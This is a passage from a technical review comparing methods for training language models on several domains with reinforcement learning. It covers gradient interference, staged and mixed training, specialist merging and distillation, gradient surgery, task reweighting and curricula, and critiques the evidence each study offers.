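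Noise could easily account for the near-zero cosines between mathematics and question answering, but it is less likely to explain the cosine of 0.00001 between complete runs. Noise energy would have to be about 100,000 times signal energy to make identical underlying changes look that unrelated. Noise also matters less over a complete run, because consistent movements grow in proportion to the number of steps, while independent errors grow only with its square root. Noise may still have lowered the measured cosine from a modest true value.

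### Why the results differ

All three groups found little overlap or no useful signal in ordinary cosines, so they disagree mainly about whether skills survive later training. Several differences between the studies could explain this disagreement.

| Study | Model | Compared quantities | Result for earlier or other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters, adapters | Weight changes over whole runs | All four domains improved in staged training |
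| Ding and colleagues | 4 billion parameters | Gradients during mixed training | Mathematics fell by 8.8 points in staged training |
| Lin and colleagues | 4 billion parameters, last block and output layer | Gradients before two single updates | Damage varied between repetitions |

Model size probably doesn't explain the loss of mathematical skill. Zhu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model in stages, and it did better on average than separate models for each domain. The model that lost mathematical skill is between their two models in size.

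Adapters don't explain the difference either, because staged training also worked when Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights. Mixing domains did hurt science more with adapters. Mixed training left science scores 5.3 points below training on science alone, compared with 0.9 points when all weights were trainable. The small number of trainable directions may have forced a compromise that the full network could avoid, although the models also learned more overall when all weights were trained.

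Adapters can also affect the cosines. A standard adapter multiplies two small matrices, one of which starts with random values. If those values differ between two runs, each run can at first change a layer's weights only within its own subspace. With a rank of 64 and a layer with 1,536 inputs, even identical gradients would then produce weight changes with a cosine of only about 64/1,536, or 0.04. Cosines between adapter runs are therefore meaningful only if the runs start with the same matrices.

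The choice of domains could matter, since Zhu and colleagues did not include creative writing. But question answering caused three quarters of the loss that Ding and colleagues observed, and it resembles the science domain in Zhu and colleagues' study. Easier mathematics tests don't explain the contrast either, because both studies used AIME 2025. Zhu and colleagues' staged 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 33.1%, slightly above the 32.7% of the model trained only on mathematics, while Ding and colleagues' model fell from 66.6% to 56.0% during the last two stages.

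The amount of training and the size of the gains seem the most plausible explanation for the different losses. In Ding and colleagues' study, training on code and mathematics raised the mathematics score by 23.3 points, and training on question answering then lowered it by 6.6. Their Phi model gained 8.0 points in mathematics and lost 0.6. Zhu and colleagues' smaller model gained about 5 to 6 points from full training on mathematics alone and lost nothing in the staged run. Longer training moves the weights farther, and damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance. Three cases with different models can't establish this relation, but varying the length of one stage while holding the others fixed would test it.

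Much of the mathematics gain may also have come from a general habit, such as finishing within the 16,384-token limit. Training on code alone raised the mathematics score by 16 points, and training on question answering alone raised it by 12. If later training on question answering changed such a habit, the mathematics score could fall without the model losing any mathematical knowledge. Comparing the lengths of correct and unfinished responses after each stage would help decide between these explanations.

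### Gradient size and learning progress

Domains can also interfere with each other through differences in gradient size. Wu and colleagues used GRPO with a small KL penalty to train three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on equal amounts of data from several domains. They estimated squared gradient norms with the split-batch method, using only gradients from the last attention block.

In a mixture of programming, a number puzzle, mathematics and financial questions, programming gradients had a squared length up to 15 times that of mathematics gradients. In a mixture of three mathematics datasets, simple arithmetic gradients had a squared length up to 33 times that of the others (5.7 times the length), so arithmetic dominated the shared update. Yet arithmetic's reward rose least in the second half of training, and programming was among the slowest domains to improve in the first mixture.

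A domain with a large gradient may have little room for improvement, because the gradient also depends on curvature. For a quadratic loss with curvature c, the squared gradient equals 2c times the remaining loss. Two domains with the same remaining loss can therefore have squared gradients that differ by a factor of 33 if their curvatures differ by that factor. Wu and colleagues found that within one domain, gradients tended to be larger when the average absolute advantage was larger. But advantages, rewards and response lengths did not explain the differences in gradient size between domains.

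They also tested whether training more often on domains with large gradients would help. Their sampling rule gave these domains higher probabilities but kept every domain's probability at 10% or more. The table shows average test accuracy in percent.

| Model | Four domains, equal | Four domains, by gradient | Three mathematics sets, equal | Three mathematics sets, by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
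| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4 | 50.5 | 63.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 46.1 | 55.6 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0 | 60.5 | 69.7 | 66.0 |

Sampling by gradient size lowered the average in five of the six comparisons. This is fairly good evidence against using gradient size to choose what to train on, but it doesn't directly show that the original imbalance was harmful, because Wu and colleagues did not test correcting it by giving more weight to domains with small gradients.

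### Does gradient similarity predict transfer?

The most direct comparison of gradient similarity with transfer comes from a study of language-model agents, which act over several turns in simulated environments. In *RISED*, Wang, Salekin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model only on WebShop, an online shopping environment, and also tested it on database queries, household tasks and tasks in everyday applications. At 19 checkpoints, they computed the cosine between the training gradient and the gradient in each test environment, and compared it with the rise in reward since the first measurement.

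They compared this with how similar the behavior was between environments. Another language model labeled each attempt from a fixed list of behaviors, such as revising a plan after a failure or repeating a failed action. The label counts formed a profile for each environment, and the cosine between two profiles measured their similarity. The table gives rank correlations with the rise in reward.

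| Training environment | Test environments | Gradient similarity | Behavior similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | Other three | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Shopping | All four | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Databases | Other three | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Databases | All four | 0.41 | 0.76 |

When the model trained on shopping, behavior similarity identified the most improved environment at all 19 checkpoints, while gradient similarity did so at eight. Random guessing among four environments would be right about five times. The most improved environment was probably shopping itself in most cases, so gradient similarity may often have failed to identify even the environment the model was training on.

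The correlations rest on two training runs, and successive checkpoints within a run are not independent. The correlations can also be unstable. When Wang and colleagues counted only desirable behaviors, the behavior measure's correlation with improvement in the other environments was −0.52 for shopping and +0.50 for databases. The behavior profiles also come from the same checkpoints as the rewards. A model that has begun to succeed will have a different profile, so part of the correlation may reflect improvement that has already happened.

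The gradients in this comparison also differ from those used in training, because Wang and colleagues weighted each response by its raw reward, whereas GRPO uses zero-sum advantages. Raw rewards keep the shared direction that the advantages would cancel, and they make the estimate noisier. The comparison also used all the improvement since the first checkpoint, but a gradient describes the effect of the next small step. If reward in an environment had already risen a lot, there might be little left to gain, and the gradient would be small and hard to estimate. A fairer test would compare a noise-corrected cosine at each checkpoint with the change in reward over the next 25 steps.

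## Full training runs: mixing, sequencing, separating and correcting

Gradient similarity predicts transfer poorly, so the surest way to judge interference is to train complete models in different ways and compare their final scores. But a remedy can look good in these comparisons because nobody tuned plain mixed training, or because the remedy received more training. It can also raise scores by giving a weak domain more weight, which would help even if no gradients conflicted.

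### Mixed training against combined specialists

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares in detail the two main ways to train on several domains. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 14 million supervised examples and started every later run from that model. They used GRPO to train five specialists for 400 steps each, in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use, where the model calls software over several turns. They trained another model for 1,000 steps on all five datasets mixed together. They also combined the specialists into one model by distillation, in which a student learns to match the specialists' token probabilities.

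The table gives benchmark averages in percent. Each specialist's score is for its own domain.

| Domain | Starting model | Specialist | Distilled model | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 53.7 | 74.0 | 77.5 | 77.3 |
| Code | 54.0 | 61.9 | 61.1 | 59.9 |
| Science | 24.2 | 30.0 | 31.2 | 30.4 |
| Instruction following | 59.0 | 75.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 |
| Tool use | 50.1 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 60.7 |

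Mixed training matched or beat the specialist in every domain except code, where it scored 2.0 points lower. This meets the definition of negative transfer, but the mixed run also trained on less code. If its batches were proportional to dataset size, it trained on the equivalent of 219 specialist steps of code, while the specialist trained for 400.

The tool-use result is more surprising because the mixed run beat the specialist by 1.6 points with only about 117 steps' worth of tool-use data. Training on any one of the other four domains alone left the tool-use score between 49.6 and 50.6, so those domains seem to help only when the model also trains on tool use.

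Mixed training took 10,051 GPU hours, 58% of the 17,230 needed to train and distill the specialists. Most of the saving came from running fewer steps, about 1,000 compared with 2,000 across the five specialists. The average step used more GPU time in the mixed run, at 10.1 GPU hours compared with 7.9.

The researchers also compared the two approaches at an equal number of steps. Merging specialists trained for 200 steps each gave an average of 57.0 over nine benchmarks, compared with 61.2 for the 1,000-step mixed run. At the rates of the full runs, the shorter specialists would have needed about 7,900 GPU hours, so the mixed run still had an advantage in computing time. All the GRPO runs used nearly the same settings, with no separate tuning for either approach.

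Improvements that carry over between domains probably explain much of the mixed run's lead. The mathematics specialist raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 42.7% to 58.5%, more than the science specialist achieved. The instruction-following specialist raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 56.0% to 67.8%. In a mixed run, every domain can build on such gains, while separate specialists each have to learn them.

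### What the averages hide

A higher average can conceal losses on individual problems. The researchers compared the mixed model with the mathematics specialist on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, using 64 attempts at each. By the listed success rates, the mixed model did better on 12 problems, worse on nine and equally well on nine. (The accompanying text instead counts 16 gains and 11 losses.)

The mixed model gained 21 to 50 percentage points on four problems, which accounts for more than its whole net improvement. On the other 26, it was on average 2.4 points worse. Its two largest losses, from 91% to 70% and from 81% to 58%, are each about three standard errors. But two mathematics-only runs with different random seeds might also differ this much on single problems, so attributing the losses to the other domains would require a second such run.

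A larger loss appeared in a skill that the training did not reward. The researchers asked each model to judge from its reasoning alone whether its own answer would be correct. The starting model judged correctly 83.3% of the time on average, the distilled model 81.0% and the mixed model only 58.1%. On instruction-following prompts, the mixed model judged correctly 27.5% of the time.

The researchers interpret this drop as a sign of interference between domains. But the mixed model followed the instructions correctly on 93.5% of those prompts, so it must have wrongly rejected its reasoning on about two thirds of them. The scoring program also counted any unreadable verdict as a rejection, so formatting failures may explain some of the drop. Longer training is another possible cause, since the mixed run had 2.5 times as many steps as any specialist run. A single-domain run of 1,000 steps would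 help separate the effects of mixing and duration.

The weight changes give little indication of which skills will suffer. In one middle layer, each specialist had noticeably changed about 30% of the weights. For any two specialists, both had changed 45% to 48% of the weights that either had changed, compared with 18% for random sets of the same size. Their changes to the shared weights had small positive cosines. This large overlap accompanied mostly positive transfer.

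### Merging and distilling specialists

Weight merging combines the specialists without further training, as in the Parallel-RL method of Zhu and colleagues. Averaging the five models gave a mean score of only 53.7, probably because it divides each specialist's changes by five. TIES-merging, which drops small changes and resolves disagreements in sign, reached 61.0. Distillation reached 61.6 but took another 1,452 GPU hours.

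A merge can help one domain and harm the other. Merging the mathematics and code specialists raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 77.7% to 80.3%, but lowered accuracy on one version of the LiveCodeBench programming test from 65.0% to 60.4%. Merging the code and tool-use specialists instead raised the LiveCodeBench score to 66.5%. The researchers found that a specialist tended to help its partner's domain when its policy on that domain's prompts was close to the merged policy in KL divergence. They chose the cutoff for "close" themselves and write that it needs further study.

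Distillation puts all the skills back into one set of parameters, so it also brings back the possibility of interference. In the on-policy version, the student writes a response, and training moves its token probabilities towards those of the specialist for that domain. If π_d is the specialist for the domain of prompt x, the student minimizes

Σ w(x) KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_d(·|x) ).

This is the weighted sum of gaps that joint reinforcement learning minimizes, except that the specialist replaces the tilted target. A student that cannot match all the specialists will still be a compromise between them.

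Distillation does, however, remove the condition that produces ray interference, which is that learning speed depends on the student's own success rate. The specialist provides a training signal for every token, even if all the student's responses are wrong. In this experiment the student beat the specialist in four domains and trailed it by 0.8 points in code, so any compromise was mild.

Developers have used both approaches. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 trained on mixed domains, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained specialists and then combined them. This division is simplified, since R1 also had an earlier stage with only reasoning tasks. Distillation's lead of 0.6 points over the best weight merge would hardly justify the extra computation. *To Mix or To Merge* suggests that developers like distillation because they can adjust each teacher's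 weight and schedule during training.

### Mathematics before chat, and chat before mathematics

A program can check the answers in all five of those domains. In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery*, Cai, Liang and colleagues (2026) combined mathematics with open-ended chat, which they scored with a learned reward model. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on about 8,000 prompts from each domain. The chat score is the average of three benchmarks that other language models judge, and one of the benchmarks runs from −100 to 100. An epoch is one pass through a domain's prompts.

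| Training | Mathematics | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2 epochs | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat, 2 epochs | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Chat, 4 epochs | 58.7 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics 2, then chat 2 | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat 2, then mathematics 2 | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Chat 4, then mathematics 2 | 61.6 | 47.2 |
| Chat 4, then mathematics 4 | 60.0 | 40.3 |

Training on mathematics after chat lowered the chat score by 6.9 points. The reverse order lowered the mathematics score by only 1.3 points, but the chat score ended 9.6 points below that of the model trained only on chat. Cai and colleagues call the drop in the first case forgetting and the lower chat score in the second rigidity, because early training on mathematics seems to limit what the model later learns about chat.

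Cai and colleagues link rigidity to entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Entropy usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. A model that had already trained on mathematics had lower entropy throughout its chat stage than one trained on chat alone. With lower entropy, the model samples less varied responses, so it has fewer chances to find better ones. This explanation is plausible but rests on a correlation, because they did not hold entropy fixed while changing the order of the domains.

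They recommend training first on domains that keep entropy high, here chat. Their results for Llama-3.1-8B do not support this advice. Training that model on chat and then mathematics gave a chat score of −0.1, compared with 31.0 in the other order. The mathematics score was only 3.9 points higher with chat first, so the average over all benchmarks was 6.4 points lower.

Some of the forgetting also seems to involve the form of the answer more than the skill. When Cai and colleagues rewarded the model only for correct answers in the mathematics stage, its mathematics score rose quickly and then dropped sharply during chat training. When they also required the model to mark its reasoning and response with tags in a fixed order, the score started lower but kept rising through the chat stage.

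The study's most extreme result is also easier to explain as a change of format than as a loss of ability. After training on mathematics, chat and instruction following in that order, the Qwen model scored 0.9 on mathematics, but its average on general knowledge and logic was 35.3, about as high as any other model's in the comparison. A model is unlikely to lose nearly all its mathematics while keeping its general knowledge and logic. If it mainly stopped presenting answers in a readable form, a short refresher like the one Ding and colleagues tested might restore most of the score.

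### Mixing the two domains in each batch

The Qwen model scored 58.9 on mathematics and 38.0 on chat after training on equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts for the same number of steps as the staged runs. The mathematics score rose steadily with the share of mathematics prompts, while the chat score showed no simple trend. Even with 90% mathematics prompts, the model scored lower on mathematics than the one trained only on mathematics.

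Cai and colleagues conclude that changing the proportions cannot remove the interference. But the last comparison is not quite fair, because the mathematics-only runs used a KL coefficient of 0.0001 or zero, while the mixed runs used 0.001. The researchers took most settings from earlier work and did not tune them separately for mixed training.

Another run casts doubt on the idea that conflict between mathematics and chat caused the low chat score. When Cai and colleagues added instruction following as a third domain, plain mixing scored 59.3 on mathematics and 49.3 on chat. This chat score was higher than after two epochs of chat alone, even though mathematics and chat were still in the same batches. Instruction-following data may help with chat, or the first mixed run may have scored low on chat by chance.

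They also measured the gradients and found that those for mathematics and chat often conflicted and differed greatly in length. Frequent negative cosines are weak evidence of conflict by themselves, because noise alone can produce them.

### Gradient surgery module by module

PCGrad compares two domains' gradients over the whole network, so it can miss a conflict in some layers if the gradients agree strongly in others. A conflict in one layer can also change the update in all the others. Modular gradient surgery applies PCGrad's projection separately within each module, such as the attention block or the feed-forward block of one layer.

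Suppose a network has two modules with one parameter each, and the gradients are (1, 2) for mathematics and (−1, 3) for chat. Their inner product is 5, so PCGrad changes nothing, even though the gradients conflict in the first module. The modular method sets the first entry of each gradient to zero and keeps the second. With two domains, the resulting update has a nonnegative inner product with each gradient in every module, so to first order it harms neither domain.

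The table shows averages over all benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and logic.

| Model and domains | Plain mixing | PCGrad | Modular surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, two domains | 40.4 | 44.2 | 44.9 |
| Llama, two domains | 25.9 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| Qwen, three domains | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |
| Llama, three domains | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |

Modular surgery had the highest average each time, but its lead over plain mixing was only 0.4 points for Qwen with three domains. With two domains, its lead over PCGrad was 0.1 points for Llama and 0.7 for Qwen. These are single scores without error bars.

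The gains were also uneven. On Qwen with two domains, the score on one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, rose from 26.2 to 59.3, and this increase accounts for two thirds of the average improvement. Scores on the other two chat benchmarks rose by 1.2 and 3.5 points. On Llama, modular surgery scored lower than plain mixing on mathematics (33.5 compared with 34.1).

Even a reliable gain would not show that removing conflict was what helped, because projection also changes the domains' weights. If two gradients have a cosine of −κ, PCGrad's update is exactly

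( 1 + κ|g₂|/|g₁| ) g₁ + ( 1 + κ|g₁|/|g₂| ) g₂.

The domain with the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. If g₂ is five times as long as g₁ and the cosine between them is only −0.1, g₁ gets a weight of 1.5 and g₂ a weight of 1.02. The modular method adjusts these weights separately in every module at every step. Cai and colleagues did not include a run with weights fixed at the same average values, which would show whether adjusting them from step to step matters. This control is especially important because PCGrad's results fell on the curve of fixed weights in the earlier multi-task comparisons.

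In a test of which modules matter, leaving the normalization layers out of gradient surgery sharply lowered both mathematics and chat scores, although these layers contain the fewest parameters. Gradient conflict in these layers may be unusually harmful. The drop may also reflect large variation between runs, which repeated runs could reveal.

The projections took only about 163 seconds in a run of about 30 hours, and spreading the stored gradients over many GPUs limited the extra memory. Module-level surgery also beat plain GRPO in the comparison by Lin and colleagues, though by less than OSOL did.

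### Giving weak tasks more weight

Some methods change the weights openly and leave the gradients' directions alone. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task GRPO*, aim to raise the accuracy of the worst task. Each task k has a weight z_k, and the weights sum to one. After every step, the algorithm computes

s_k = (latest improvement on task k) + λ × (current reward on task k).

It then lowers the weight of tasks whose s_k is above the weighted average and raises the weight of the others. A large λ gives the most weight to the task with the lowest reward, while a small λ shifts the weight to tasks that have stopped improving.

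The improvement term prevents a problem that Ramesh and colleagues saw when they used reward alone. The weight of the worst task quickly approached one, and the other tasks received almost no training until one of them became the worst.

The weights have the intended effect only if each task's share of the prompts with nonzero gradients matches its weight. Suppose two tasks have equal weight, but 80% of the prompts in one and 20% in the other produce groups with identical rewards, which give no gradient. Out of 100 prompts split evenly between the tasks, the first then contributes 10 nonzero gradients and the second 40. The algorithm estimates these rates, samples more prompts from the first task and refills the batch until the proportions match the weights.

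Ramesh and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion parameters on number puzzles, logic puzzles and ARC, a test of inferring rules from examples. They compared their method with GRPO and with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Like the new method, DAPO replaces groups with identical rewards, but it samples all tasks at equal rates. With three difficulty levels per task family, nine tasks in all, the new method raised worst-task accuracy by 16 points over GRPO and 6 over DAPO at λ = 1.2. It reached 46.3%, compared with 41.1% for the best run that trained on the task families in sequence.

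Raising λ in this experiment increased worst-task accuracy and reduced average accuracy, as expected when training time moves from easy tasks to a hard one. With only three tasks of medium difficulty, the method improved both measures. The other methods had kept training on number puzzles after the model was good at them, with little further gain.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, science questions and ARC gave a similar result. Its worst-task accuracy was 12.6 points above DAPO's, and it reached DAPO's final level in 5.5 hours instead of 13.3. The time comparison is useful because refilling batches requires extra responses, so runs with the same number of steps can use different amounts of computation.

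By design, these gains come from reweighting, and they show how much a plain mixture can lose when it divides training badly. The experiments had no baseline with tuned fixed weights, so they do not establish that the weights need to change during training. Weighting also cannot help with prompts that the model never solves, which is the problem POPE addresses.

### Choosing domains by gradient alignment

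A curriculum determines which domain to train on next. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes one called TAC, which favors domains whose gradients agree with those of the other domains. TAC is one of the few practical tests of whether cosine similarity between gradients can guide training.

At each step, TAC picks one domain and trains on 64 of its prompts, with four responses to each. It compresses the gradient of the last four layers to 4,096 numbers by random projection, scales the resulting vector to unit length and adds it to a running average for that domain. Every second step, it computes the mean cosine similarity between each domain's running average and those of the other domains, then rescales these means so that the lowest is near 0 and the highest near 1 to get each domain's transfer score.

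A second score uses the average absolute advantage to measure how much the model can currently learn from the domain. For a group of four responses, this average is 1 if two are correct, 0.87 if one is correct and 0 if none are. TAC gives the transfer score 80% of the weight and the learning score 20%, then samples domains with higher combined scores more often.

Yang and colleagues tested TAC on six domains with 1,000 prompts each. The table gives average accuracy in percent over three seeds.

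| Curriculum | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal sampling | 31.8 | 29.2 |
| Mathematics first, then the rest | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Learning score only | 32.1 | 28.5 |
| TAC | 33.9 | 31.3 |

All methods had the same data and computing budget, and TAC added less than 1% to the running time. The gain of 2.1 points over equal sampling on each model is larger than the variation between seeds. But on the Qwen model, about 40% of the gain came from one logic-puzzle benchmark, where the scores for equal sampling varied widely between seeds.

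TAC sampled mathematics least. The gradients for mathematics and code aligned weakly, and often negatively, with those of the other domains. In separate single-domain runs, which fit this ranking, training on questions about tables raised accuracy on predicting program behavior by 14.6 points, while training on mathematics raised it by 5.0. TAC's score for mathematics did not predict results on mathematics itself, since TAC still improved accuracy on the MATH benchmark from 59.6% to 60.1% on Qwen and from 41.9% to 46.9% on Llama.

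TAC's success seems to conflict with the weak correlations that Wang and colleagues found between gradient similarity and transfer. TAC averages its gradients over many steps, which reduces noise, and it uses zero-sum advantages, whereas Wang and colleagues used raw rewards. It also needs only a rough ranking of the domains, not a prediction for each pair.

Noise may still influence that ranking. If two domains have the same true cosine with a third, but noise-to-signal ratios of 9 and 99, the first domain's measured cosine will be about 3.2 times as large as the second's. TAC may therefore partly favor domains with less noisy gradients over domains that help others. Noise cannot explain consistently negative cosines, so it is probably not the only factor for mathematics and code.

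The ablation without the transfer score is a weak comparison because about half of its training was on science questions. A fixed mixture with TAC's average proportions would be a better test. If it did as well, the benefit would come from training more on tables and logic, and a developer could find those proportions in other ways. *PAC* (2026) describes another adaptive curriculum, which assigns individual samples, rather than whole batches, to domains.

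### Updating the domains one after another

*Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes curvature-guided policy optimization (CGPO), which takes into account how gradients change as the parameters move. CGPO replaces one step on a mixed batch with a series of smaller steps, one per domain, in random order, and recomputes the gradient after each. It then moves the parameters a chosen fraction of the way from their original values to those reached by the small steps.

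With two domains and a step size of η, updating domain 1 first and then domain 2 gives

θ′ ≈ θ + η( g₁ + g₂ ) + η² H₂g₁,

where H₂ is the matrix of second derivatives of domain 2's objective. The first two terms are the ordinary joint step. The last one appears because domain 2's gradient has changed by the time the algorithm uses it. Averaged over both orders, this extra term is

(η²/2)( H₂g₁ + H₁g₂ ) = (η²/2) ∇⟨ g₁, g₂ ⟩.

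It moves the parameters in the direction that increases the inner product of the two gradients, which reduces the conflict between them. The algorithm doesn't need to compute second derivatives to do this.

However, a larger inner product does not always mean that the gradients agree better. In the two-parameter model without a penalty, the cosine is −0.98 everywhere, so a negative inner product can rise towards zero only if the gradients become shorter. The extra term would then push training towards regions where the model learns slowly.

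*Harmony in Diversity* (2026) raises a different objection: the extra term is proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, while the direct effect of one prompt on another is proportional to η, so the correction could be tiny at the small learning rates common in this kind of training. The paper's method, MCPO, works on the direct, first-order effect instead. It estimates which segments of responses help or compete with each other across domains.

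Liang and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics, code, science and creative writing. They report that CGPO produced faster reward gains and better results on seven benchmarks than joint training, curricula and gradient balancing. But besides changing the curvature term, taking several steps per batch can raise the effective learning rate, a concern they discuss. If each small step goes through Adam, its rescaling can also reduce the advantage of domains with large gradients. To isolate the effect of curvature, one could compare CGPO with a run that takes the same number of small steps on mixed batches.

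### Conflict between the reward and the KL penalty

Probabilistic conflict resolution (PCR) also projects gradients, but it addresses a different conflict, between the gradient of the reward and the gradient of the KL penalty, each averaged over the whole batch. *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (Qiang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a model with 8 billion parameters, these two gradients persistently opposed each other in the middle and later feed-forward layers.

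The reward and penalty gradients can oppose each other even when there is only one prompt. At the tilted target, they cancel exactly, so their cosine is −1 whenever they are nonzero. A negative cosine between them can therefore mean that training has reached its goal.

If g_r is the reward gradient and g_k the penalty gradient, PCR uses

g_r − α ( ⟨ g_r, g_k ⟩ / |g_k|² ) g_k.

Setting α = 1 gives PCGrad's projection, and α = 0 leaves the reward gradient unchanged. PCR sets α to the reward gradient's share of the two gradients' total noise variance, so it removes more of the conflicting part when the reward gradient is noisier relative to the other gradient. It does this only in feed-forward layers and adds the two gradients as usual elsewhere.

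On three models trained for mathematics, PCR scored 2.5 to 2.7 points higher than GRPO on average over five benchmarks. A weaker effective penalty might explain part of this gain, because in the feed-forward layers the formula only trims the reward gradient and never adds a pull back towards the reference policy. With α below 1, the update there is zero only when the reward gradient is zero.

Qiang and colleagues partly address this possibility by testing GRPO with a range of KL coefficients on the 8-billion-parameter model, which is a fairer baseline than a single untuned coefficient. They report that PCR achieved a better combination of mathematics accuracy and general text prediction than GRPO did at any of those settings. But PCR never compares gradients from different prompts, so it could improve that combination without changing interference between prompts.
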